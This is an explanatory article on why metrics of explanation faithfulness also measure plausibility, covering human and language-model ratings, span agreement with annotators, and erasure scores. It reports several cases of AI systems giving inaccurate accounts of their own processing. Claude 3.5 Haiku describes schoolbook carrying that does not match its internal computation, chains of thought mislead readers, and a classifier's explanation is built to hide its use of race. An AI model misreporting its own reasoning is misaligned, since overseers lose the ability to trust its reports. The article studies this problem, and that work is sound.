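# How metrics of explanation faithfulness also measure plausibility

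## What is the difference between a faithful explanation and a plausible one?

People who use machine-learning models, or are affected by them, often want to know why a model made a particular decision. A doctor may want to check that a diagnosis rests on the right symptoms, and a developer may want to trace an error to its source. In the United States, the law requires a creditor who refuses someone a loan to state the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that when a model makes the decision, those reasons must reflect the real basis for it.

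Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the model's decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader, whether or not it is true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness in terms of the model's "true reasoning process", while Shanklin and colleagues refer to the model's behaviour. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding. Under all these definitions, faithfulness depends on the model and plausibility depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which a layperson may find convincing but a doctor may see through.

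An invented classifier makes the distinction concrete. It labels a film review "positive" exactly when the review contains the word "director", and nothing else in the text has any effect. Given the review "The director draws a moving performance from the lead", it outputs "positive". Consider two explanations of that output:

- Explanation A: the reviewer calls the performance moving.
- Explanation B: the review contains the word "director".

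Most people would offer something like A, which is plausible because it is a correct remark about the review. But it is unfaithful to the classifier, since deleting "moving" leaves the label the same. Changing "director" to "filmmaker" flips the label, and B is a faithful and complete explanation of the decision. B is still implausible, because mentioning a director is no reason to think well of a film. Real classifiers pick up cues of this sort from their training data. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) examines one that had learned to represent the name "Spielberg" as similar to words of genuine praise.

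A misleading explanation can lead people to trust a model they would otherwise reject. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, the two features that the law students in their study most wanted such a system to leave out. They asked 41 of the students whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it, after showing each student either its actual rules or one of three explanations. Of those who saw the actual rules, 9.1% would trust it, compared with 88% of those who saw an explanation that omitted race and gender and cited earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The percentages are rough because each group had only about ten people, but the gap is very wide. Trust in the classifier is also not quite the same as plausibility, since a reader can believe that a model uses race and refuse to deploy it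 for that reason.

The misleading explanation also reproduced 98.2% of the classifier's decisions, because other facts about a defendant carry much the same information as race and gender. In the extreme case, where two features always have the same value, Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation citing only one of them will match every decision of a classifier that uses only the other. Matching a model's outputs therefore doesn't prove that an explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

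### Highlights, free text and self-explanations

One form of explanation for text models is the highlight rationale, a set of input words that a person or a model marks as the evidence for a decision. For explanation B it would be the single word "director", and for A perhaps "moving performance". Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of human-written explanations, note that some researchers prefer to say just "highlight" because "rationale" suggests human-like intent.

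A free-text explanation justifies an answer in ordinary sentences and can use knowledge that the input lacks. In one example from the review, the task is to say whether two sentences conflict, one placing a race dog on a track and the other placing it in its yard. Highlights can only mark words in those sentences, whereas a free-text explanation can supply the missing link: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Structured explanations, such as a chain of facts that leads to an answer, fall between highlights and free text.

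A self-explanation is a language model's explanation of its own answer, and it can take several forms. Agarwal and colleagues describe a model that judges the sentence "The movie was boring but visually ok" to be negative. The model might name "boring" as the word that mattered, or write that the answer would have been positive if that word had been "great". It might also write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), separates systems that predict and then explain from systems that explain and then predict. The order matters because an explanation that comes after the answer cannot have produced it. A chain of thought comes early enough to have produced the answer, but the model may have settled on that answer regardless.

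Self-explanations tend to be plausible, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to training. Language models learn from an enormous body of human writing, and human feedback then pushes them further towards answers that people find sensible. Neither step requires the explanations to be true of the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. The researchers asked it for 36 + 59 and traced how it computed the answer. One pathway estimated the total at about 92, another worked out that the last digit must be 5 because 6 + 9 ends in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and added the tens, which is how schools teach addition but not what the researchers found inside the model. On their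 account, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to add by a different process, so there was little to make its explanation match its computation.

### Why every faithfulness score is a stand-in

We know the reason behind the film classifier's output because someone wrote its rule. Training a large language model adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, without anyone writing the rules, so researchers have to discover what those numbers jointly do on a given input.

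Researchers can discover some of what a model computes. When Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their tools suggested that it first represented "Texas" and then produced "Austin". To check this, they suppressed the internal features for Texas and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence because the check could have failed. But the tools gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even then captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also rely on a more readable substitute model that copies the original imperfectly. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat this kind of intervention as the best standard available but conclude that it does not scale, because each prompt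 takes so much human work.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool from Anthropic that puts a model's internal states into English. The researchers train one copy of a model to describe an activation, the list of numbers that encodes the model's state at one point in its processing. They train a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The reward is higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. The descriptions helped the team find faulty training data that had led a model to answer English prompts in Russian. They also contain false claims, such as that a text mentions a king when it does not. When a description attributes an unspoken belief to the model, such as that it is being tested, the team has no ground truth to check it against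 because the belief is unobservable.

Šekrst and Geld object to the training target itself. A successful round trip shows that the English carries enough information to identify the activation, but a sentence can do that while misdescribing what the activation does. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reflects the same difficulty by calling some descriptions "plausible" rather than "true", because there is no ground truth about the underlying computation.

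Researchers who want to score the faithfulness of many explanations therefore have to measure something else that they hope correlates with it. They ask people or language models to rate explanations, compare the words an explanation cites with those annotators marked, test whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behavior, or change the input and check whether the explanation mentions the change. Any of these measures may track what produced the decision, but that is hard to test without the ground truth.

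### Jacovi and Goldberg's argument

Jacovi and Goldberg complained in 2020 that many papers did not clearly distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, that some conflated the two, and that most never named the one they were evaluating. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

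They recommend that evaluators state which property they are measuring and avoid using human judgements of an explanation's quality to test faithfulness. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. In the film example, suppose another classifier outputs "positive" exactly when a review contains "moving". It gives the review above the same label, but explanation A is now true. A judge who sees the review, the label and explanation A has the same information in both cases, and so has no basis for rating A differently.

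Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out judging faithfulness by gold labels, the answers that humans provide as correct. An explanation method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and gold labels bring in human ideas of what the model should have done. The "director" classifier would label "The director should be ashamed" as positive, and a faithful explanation would again cite "director". An annotator would call the review negative and point to "ashamed", so a score based on the annotator's answer would penalise the explanation for describing the model correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg also want the same tests applied to models whose designers call them inherently interpretable. They cite attention weights, which indicate how much a model draws on each word, as a supposedly transparent mechanism whose faithfulness later studies put in doubt.

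The remaining guideline is that evaluators should not infer faithfulness from how well users perform with an explanation's help. Jacovi and Goldberg defend it with a fictional system that explains each output with a heat map, a colouring of the input that shows how much each word supposedly mattered. The heat map highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they tend to accept the correct outputs and reject the wrong ones. Their performance improves even though everything the heat map shows about which words mattered is false by design. Any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will produce some benefit of this kind.

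Experiments with real users give less stark results. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared informative with random explanations of an accurate text classifier. Users reported the same trust either way, but they followed the classifier's recommendations more often when the explanations were informative.

The guidelines still allow some human involvement in faithfulness tests. In one existing method that Jacovi and Goldberg survey, people see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output. Their predictions are checked against the model's actual output, and they are not asked whether the explanation is good. Tests of this kind have since produced some of the more encouraging results about self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that the self-explanations of every model studied helped other models predict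 that model's behaviour.

Researchers at the time mostly treated faithfulness as all or nothing, and repeatedly used counterexamples to show that particular methods were unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this was unproductive, because an explanation loses information by simplifying and so will diverge from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They asked for graded measures, whose design they left to others, that could show when a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice, perhaps for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space.

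That work is unfinished. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind existing tests: that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, and that parts of an input contribute independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of these holds for large language models, whose answers can vary between runs or change when a comma is removed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this mainly to the concept of faithfulness, which does not specify what an explanation claims about a model or which comparisons should test that claim.

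Measures can disagree in this way even when they have nothing to do with human readers. Conflation is a narrower fault. A metric conflates faithfulness with plausibility if its score changes when an explanation becomes more or less plausible while the model's reasons, and the explanation's accuracy about them, stay the same. The part of the score that changes is its plausibility component. Suppose a third explanation of the film classifier's output cites the word "from". It is just as false as explanation A, since neither "from" nor "moving" affects the label, but it is much less convincing. If a metric scores A higher, the difference is due to plausibility. The same metric might still score B above both. Its scores would then depend on both the model's real reason and the reader's expectations, and you couldn't tell from a single score how much each contributed.

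## Do ratings by people or by language models measure faithfulness?

The simplest way to score an explanation is to show it to someone and ask how good it is. In a typical study, raters see an input, the model's output and one or more explanations, and score each explanation on a five- or seven-point scale. Some researchers ask only about quality, while others ask about the model's reasons. For example, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked raters in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?"

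Raters usually don't see the model's internal computation or its outputs on other versions of the input. In the film example, they would not know that changing "director" flips the label, so they would prefer explanation A, which cites the moving performance, to the faithful explanation B.

Asking raters a more precise question doesn't give them the missing evidence, so even those who try to judge faithfulness will mostly judge how well the reason fits the answer. A rater who knows that classifiers pick up odd cues might give B some credit, but would have just as much reason to credit the false explanation that cites "from".

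### Do ratings predict how useful an explanation is?

Hase and Bansal compared ratings with a measure of behaviour. If ratings track a model's real reasons, highly rated explanations should help people predict what the model will do. The researchers recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and ran 39 tests with them. One model labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation:

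- LIME approximates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum, and lists the features with their weights.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a particular word, under which the model will very probably give the same output.
- Prototype shows the most similar example that the model has learned to compare inputs with, and the features that matter to the match.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that changes the model's output.
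- Composite combines the other four.

In the relevant part of the test, students saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the edited version. They then predicted it again with an explanation of the original output, and rated that explanation. Hase and Bansal balanced the items so that students could not succeed by guessing the correct label.

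The ratings did not predict whether students got the answer right. A rise from 4 to 5 on the seven-point scale went with a change in the chance of a correct prediction of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income records (95% intervals). Students rated Composite among the best methods for both kinds of data, but it did not clearly improve their predictions for either. Prototype had the lowest average rating for income records, but it was the only method that clearly improved predictions about edited inputs, by 9.5 points across the two kinds of data. Ratings and results agreed better for LIME, which students rated highly and which improved their predictions about income records by 11 points.

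These intervals are consistent with a modest association, which Hase and Bansal say they have not ruled out. An unfaithful explanation can still help people predict a model's outputs, so the result is only indirect evidence about faithfulness.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) found a similar gap for free-text explanations. Crowd workers rated explanations written by people and by models, for commonsense questions and for pairs of sentences. The researchers measured how much each explanation helped a second model guess the first model's output, correcting for explanations that give the answer away. Ratings did not correlate well with this measure. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the second model could guess the output from the explanation alone, which added about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The workers therefore tended to reward explanations that gave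 away the answer, and an explanation can easily do that without saying anything true about how the model reached it.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested more directly whether readers can tell what influenced a model. They took chains of thought that two models had written for school arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence changed in meaning, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence on it. They then showed 80 graduates the text up to the later sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences had influenced it.

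In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader might well choose the one that restates the 60 metres.

Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody reached 50%. A scientific or technical background made no difference, and neither did taking longer over a question. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only about 40% of the time. The test is narrow, because deleting a filler remark may change only the order in which a model states the facts, not how it reaches its answer. Still, people who read a chain of thought as an account of which steps led to which were mostly wrong about the links that Levy and colleagues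 could check.

### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. This model usually receives the question, the explanation and the answer, as a human rater would. It may have more information than most people about how language models generally behave, but it has no results from experiments on the model that wrote the explanation.

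Most research on the biases of these judges concerns whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones. That is an easier problem than judging faithfulness, because researchers know the correct answers and can count the errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges questions about images with proposed answers, and varied only the explanation for each answer. Without an explanation, the judges rejected on average 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of correct ones. With an ordinary justification, they rejected 29.7% of wrong answers and 12.6% of correct ones. The justifications made the judges more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong.

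Deliberately persuasive arguments had no more effect than plain ones, and empty text in the form of an explanation had almost none. Specific support for the answer did sway the judges, and a plausible explanation provides that support whether or not it is true. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, went against the trend and rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, also found large differences between judges. On one set of factual questions, only 23.2% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B, a small model, accepted 57.8% of the answers when given them alone and 88.0% when also given the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8% when the reasoning was added, apparently because it found errors in the reasoning. Tu and colleagues also inserted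 true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning to break up its flow. Nearly all the judges became more likely to call the answer wrong, although the answer had not changed.

Length has a less uniform effect. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred longer responses even when the extra text was filler, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) raises the more general problem that language models often mix up separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. Fluency may therefore affect a model's faithfulness scores even when its instructions define faithfulness correctly.

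In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) call a solution faithful if each step follows from the earlier ones and no essential step is missing. To test judges on this, they started from 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, then removed steps or replaced them with illogical ones. After they removed 70% of the middle steps, three judges still gave the solutions an average of about 3 out of 4 for completeness. Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges took surface coherence as a sign that nothing was missing. The same judges reported an error in 40% to 55% of the solutions that had none. These are failures to assess an argument, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a judge can tell which argument a model actually used, because deleting a line from a finished solution doesn't change the process that produced it.

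### Better evidence and better questions

Judges can do more when researchers give them a known fact about the model's behaviour. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used 10,276 cases in which a hint in the prompt had led a model to switch to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Since the switch is evidence that the hint mattered, a judge only has to decide whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. Young compared three ways of deciding this: a search for set phrases, the same search followed by a panel of three language models for cases it missed, and a separate judgement by Claude Sonnet 4. The shares of chains classed as faithful were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%, respectively.

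The gap was widest for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, where the search with the panel counted 97.3% of chains as faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. The choice of method also changed the models' ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B falling from first place to seventh. Young attributes these differences to the phrase search detecting any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain treated the hint as a reason. The methods disagree because they define acknowledgement differently, which doesn't show that plausibility affected the scores. But a faithfulness rate from one judge partly reflects the standard that judge applied.

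Ratings also depend on what the judge is asked. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied language models that explain why a system of written rules refused a request, so the true reasons can be computed exactly. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too much in assets and already owned a home, either of which was enough for a refusal. The explanation mentioned only the assets, so a family that followed it would reduce its assets, apply again and be refused again. Language-model judges passed nearly every explanation when asked whether the reasons were correct, but a strong judge could identify the unhelpful ones when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The rules determine the answer to that second question, and no such rules are available for a language model's own decisions.

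### Can experts label faithfulness?

The best defense of ratings is that these raters had too little training or too little to read. An expert who sees a model's whole chain of thought may notice signs that the model did not actually reach its answer that way, such as a conclusion stated before any argument for it.

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from four language models, on questions about logic, algebra, biomedicine and common misconceptions. Two experts in language-model reasoning read each question, chain and answer, and labelled the chain faithful, unfaithful or impossible to judge. They were told that a chain with mistakes could still be faithful, because it can accurately describe the model's bad reasoning.

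The experts first labeled the cases separately, then discussed those they disagreed on or were unsure about, and then checked each other's labels. Shen and colleagues discarded any case that remained unresolved. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The experts' final kappa was very high, between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject, but it describes agreement after discussion and after the removal of the hardest cases. It doesn't measure how often two experts would independently choose the same label. High agreement also doesn't show that the labels are correct, since the readers in the study by Levy and colleagues often agreed on a wrong answer.

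Shen and colleagues then compared the labels with the output of eleven automatic methods. Some methods ask a language model to judge the chain. Others alter the chain and check whether the answer changes, or track the probability the model assigns to its answer as the chain progresses. The table gives the lowest and highest kappa across the models for some of these methods, in two of the four subjects.

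| Method | Logic | Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judges the whole chain | 0.30 to 0.59 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Language model judges each step | 0.17 to 0.34 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Add mistakes to the chain | 0.06 to 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.54 |
| Remove steps from the chain | −0.08 to 0.15 | −0.03 to 0.41 |
| Make the model answer early | −0.15 to 0.13 | −0.05 to 0.34 |
| Follow the answer's probability | −0.20 to −0.16 | −0.14 to −0.03 |
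| Guess at random | −0.15 to 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.02 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that language-model judges are the best detectors of unfaithfulness. But the judge of the whole chain read the same text as the experts, and its prompt described the same two kinds of unfaithfulness (reasons made up after the answer and breaks in the reasoning), so we would expect it to agree with the experts even if both were wrong about the model. The methods that alter the chain test the model's behaviour, and they agree with the experts much less. Either those methods are poor, which is quite possible, or the experts' labels record something other than what produced the answer.

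The labelling criteria suggest that the labels measure logical coherence. Shen and colleagues list eight signs of unfaithfulness, all of them features of the text, including skipped steps, weak or irrelevant justification, and unexplained changes of mind. Skipped steps are the most common, at 24% of the total. In one example, a model has to say what "coma" originally stood for. It writes that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, concludes that it never stood for a phrase, and chooses the correct option. The chain is labelled "unfaithful" on the grounds that it overturns earlier reasoning without an explanation. Even if that criticism is fair, it is about the quality of the argument.

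The labels also vary with whether the answer is correct. According to Shen and colleagues' counts, the experts called 52% of chains with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of chains with correct answers. Models may really be less faithful on questions that are too hard for them, or the experts may have been more suspicious of reasoning that led to a mistake. The labels alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. The experts do seem to have done more than mark errors, since the judge that checked each step for errors agreed with them less than the judge that assessed the whole chain did.

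An incoherent chain can still be evidence of unfaithfulness. If the chain leaves out a calculation that the problem needs and the model gives the right answer anyway, the model either did the calculation somewhere else or guessed. Experts are well placed to notice such gaps, so some of their "unfaithful" labels are probably correct. Shen and colleagues accept that the model's actual reasoning can't be observed in their data, and they leave checking the labels against models' internal processes to future work.

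The reverse inference, from a coherent chain to a faithful one, is much weaker. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by the method taught in school, but it had added them in another way. An expert would find none of the eight signs in that explanation.

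## Does agreement with evidence marked by annotators measure faithfulness?

Annotators can also mark the evidence in a text before any model has explained its answer. Researchers then compare the words a model cites with the words the annotators marked. They can reuse the same annotations to score any number of models, which is much cheaper than collecting new ratings for every explanation. But the annotators mark what makes an answer correct, usually without having seen the model.

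### How span agreement works

The *ERASER* benchmark (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) made this kind of scoring standard. It brings together seven datasets with marked evidence, including film reviews, reports of clinical trials and claims to fact-check, but the rules for marking differ between them. In e-SNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another, annotators had to mark words in both sentences for a contradiction but could mark words only in the second for a neutral pair. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) point out in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* that the original annotators of the film reviews were not told to find all the evidence. A word they left unmarked may therefore still support the answer.

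Span agreement is usually an F1 score. If M is the set of words that the model cites and H is the set that the annotators marked, then

F1 = 2 × |M ∩ H| / (|M| + |H|)

where |M ∩ H| is the number of words in both sets. The score is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have no word in common.

In the film example, suppose annotators mark "moving performance" as the evidence. Explanation A cites the same two words and scores 2 × 2 / (2 + 2) = 1. Explanation B, which cites "director" and is true, scores 0, and so does the false explanation that cites "from". If the annotators had marked only "moving", A would have scored 0.67, even though neither the classifier nor the explanation had changed.

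Agreement can therefore give a perfect score to a model that cites the annotators' evidence but uses something else, and a score of zero to a model that cites the cue it actually used. Explanation A and the explanation that cites "from" are equally false, so the difference between their scores comes entirely from plausibility.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, produced the second error with a simple model that recognises handwritten digits. The model multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and sums the results, so they knew exactly how much each pixel contributed. They measured agreement by checking whether the pixel with the largest contribution lay inside a box around the digit. They then changed the weights so that a pixel in the top left corner contributed most and added the same amount to every digit's score. Accuracy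 stayed at 79.51%, but agreement fell from 100% to 0%, although the explanation gave the pixels' exact contributions in both cases. The example is a little artificial, because a pixel that raises every digit's score equally can't affect which digit the model picks.

Span agreement is only a rough measure of plausibility, too. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between span agreement and how plausible people judged explanations to be. Annotators also disagree with each other. Across the ERASER datasets for which DeYoung and colleagues report it, the average F1 between individual annotators and a reference marking ranged from 0.62 to 0.87. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) reports an average kappa of only 0.36 between three annotators marking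 evidence about climate claims. Low agreement may therefore mean only that a model's explanation differs from one of several reasonable markings.

### Erasure scores

DeYoung and colleagues treated agreement with annotators as a measure of plausibility, and said that it does not establish whether a model relied on the words it cites. For faithfulness they proposed two other scores, based on what the model does when some of the input is missing. Let p(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its own answer given the full input x, and let r be the cited words. Then

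comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means the model becomes much less confident without the cited words. Low sufficiency means the cited words alone keep its confidence close to the original level. Neither formula uses the annotators' marks or the correct answer.

Suppose the film classifier gives "positive" a probability of 1 when the input contains "director" and 0 when it doesn't. The explanations then score as follows.

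| Cited words | True of the classifier? | Span agreement | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "moving performance" (A) | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "director" (B) | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "from" | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The erasure scores identify the true explanation and treat the two false ones alike, so they have no plausibility component in this case.

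Papers differ on whether higher or lower sufficiency is better. Carton and colleagues subtract the loss of confidence from 1. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign of the loss. Banerjee and colleagues count how often the model's answer stays the same. Higher is better in all three, but lower is better in ERASER, so a sufficiency of 0.05 would be excellent in ERASER and terrible in Carton and colleagues' version.

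In the first ERASER results, agreement with annotators and erasure often ranked explanation methods differently. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words in each input by three methods: attention weights, gradients (how much the output would change if a word's numerical representation changed slightly) and LIME. Attention agreed best with annotators on five of the seven datasets, but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on all seven. On the commonsense questions, its comprehensiveness was 0.080, compared with 0.223 for LIME and 0.072 for words in random order. But on e-SNLI and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, LIME scored highest on both agreement and comprehensiveness.

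### Are erasure scores free of plausibility?

Unlike the film classifier, a competent model usually can't ignore the words that people find convincing. In e-SNLI, for example, annotators marked "five" and "ten" in the pair "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and "There are ten children playing". Without those words the contradiction disappears, so a model that is good at the task should change its answer. Someone who had never seen the model could pick the same two words and get a high comprehensiveness score.

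If removing words changes a model's answer, the answer depended on them, and an explanation that cites them is correct but incomplete. Erasure tests which words mattered but doesn't show how the model used them. For example, removing either number from 36 + 59 would presumably change Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer, whatever method it uses to add. When a model is accurate, a person may be able to guess which words mattered from their own idea of what counts as evidence.

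Carton and colleagues tested how good that guess is by scoring human rationales as explanations of models. They used six datasets and four kinds of model, ranging from logistic regression to RoBERTa. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, was generally the most accurate. The human rationales' comprehensiveness for RoBERTa ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 is the best score. In five of the six datasets, their sufficiency was worse for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees). Perhaps RoBERTa relied more on the surrounding text, or perhaps it handled fragments less well.

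Individual cases show why human evidence can score badly. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the annotators' evidence left out the album's title, and the model lost almost all its confidence when it saw only what they had marked. In a Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, the annotators missed the second one, so removing the marked words made almost no difference. In a third case, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in the next. The model lost almost all its confidence when those two words were removed (comprehensiveness 0.999), but also when it saw only those words (sufficiency 0.002). Carton and colleagues count this as a failure of the metric, since the two words are enough for a person. But the low sufficiency seems right as a measure of faithfulness, because the model evidently needed something else too.

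### The effect of broken text

Deleting words leaves text unlike the model's usual input, so the model's answer may change because the text is broken. In one comparison in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), a detector classed between 39.5% and 45.5% of texts with erased words as out-of-distribution.

Hsia and colleagues showed how far this can distort the scores. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was a normal text, only the words cited by the explanation, or a text with those words removed, and added it to an ordinary classifier. Normal texts went to the classifier. When the detector recognised the cited words alone, the system reported complete confidence in the original answer, and when it recognised that they had been removed, the system reported none. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness score of explanations based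 on attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the system's answers and explanations for normal texts did not change. Even the score for explanations made of random words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the detector.

No one would build an ordinary classifier this way, but the experiment shows that erasure scores can change even when nothing about the model's normal decisions does. The explanations also remain equally plausible, so this fault is separate from conflation. Plausibility could still affect the scores because erasing words leaves broken text. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) suggests that people prefer unbroken phrases to scattered words. An unbroken phrase also looks more like normal text, and might preserve a model's confidence for that reason alone. To test this, researchers would need to compare phrases and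 scattered words that mattered equally to the model.

Several repairs make the altered text less strange:

- Retraining the model on texts with words removed makes such texts normal for it. But *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) objects that the test then no longer concerns the model that people actually use.
- Including randomly masked texts in the original training avoids that objection, and is the approach of *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). It is no help with a model that someone else has already trained.
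- A language model can fill the gaps with new words. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* found that the results stayed within the normal distribution, even for models without training on the specific task.
- *Noiser* (2025) uses softer versions of both scores, which randomly mask parts of each word's numerical representation in proportion to its supposed importance.

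The contradiction still comes from "five" and "ten." Replacing "five" with "ten" gives a normal sentence, and a competent model should still change its answer.

Models also have default answers, which can make an explanation look better or worse than it is. Annotators mark nothing in a Wikipedia comment that contains no attack. In one such case this empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971, because the model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each score with what happens when the model sees no words at all. Their corrected comprehensiveness is

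[p(x) − p(x without r)] / [p(x) − p(empty text)]

This correction largely removed a difference in FEVER between claims the evidence supports and claims it refutes. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) makes a related correction to scores that average the effects of removing more and more words. The highest and lowest possible scores depend on the model, so comparing models by their uncorrected scores can be misleading.

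Sufficiency also doesn't suit some tasks. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) found that models lost 5% to 12% in accuracy on commonsense questions when they had only the explanation. The loss was about 1% on e-SNLI, which instructed annotators to write self-contained explanations. A low score can therefore reflect the annotators' instructions.

### When is human evidence a good guess at the model's?

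A defender of span agreement could accept all this and still argue that the evidence people mark is a reasonable guess at what the model used. If a model is accurate, and especially if it learned from human rationales, it has probably learned to use the evidence people use. Direct evidence about the model's reasons is scarce, so a guess that is easy to obtain and usually right would be useful.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, offer some support for this. They trained three open language models on each of several tasks. After each pass through the training data, they measured accuracy and how closely the words selected by explanation methods agreed with those annotators had marked. One method, Input×Gradient, estimates each word's influence from its numerical representation and its gradient. On FEVER, the words it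 selected agreed more closely with the annotators' as accuracy rose in all three models, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.97.

The argument is stronger for a system in which one model extracts words and a second model answers using only those words. If the first model has learned from human rationales and agrees with them closely, the second model's answer must rest on much the same evidence. DeYoung and colleagues regarded such systems as faithful by construction and reported only their agreement with human rationales. But the guarantee doesn't cover the first model, because it reads the whole text. Hsia and colleagues describe an extractor that selects a full stop when the answer is "positive" and a comma when it is "negative". The second model does use the punctuation, but the punctuation doesn't show why the first model chose it.

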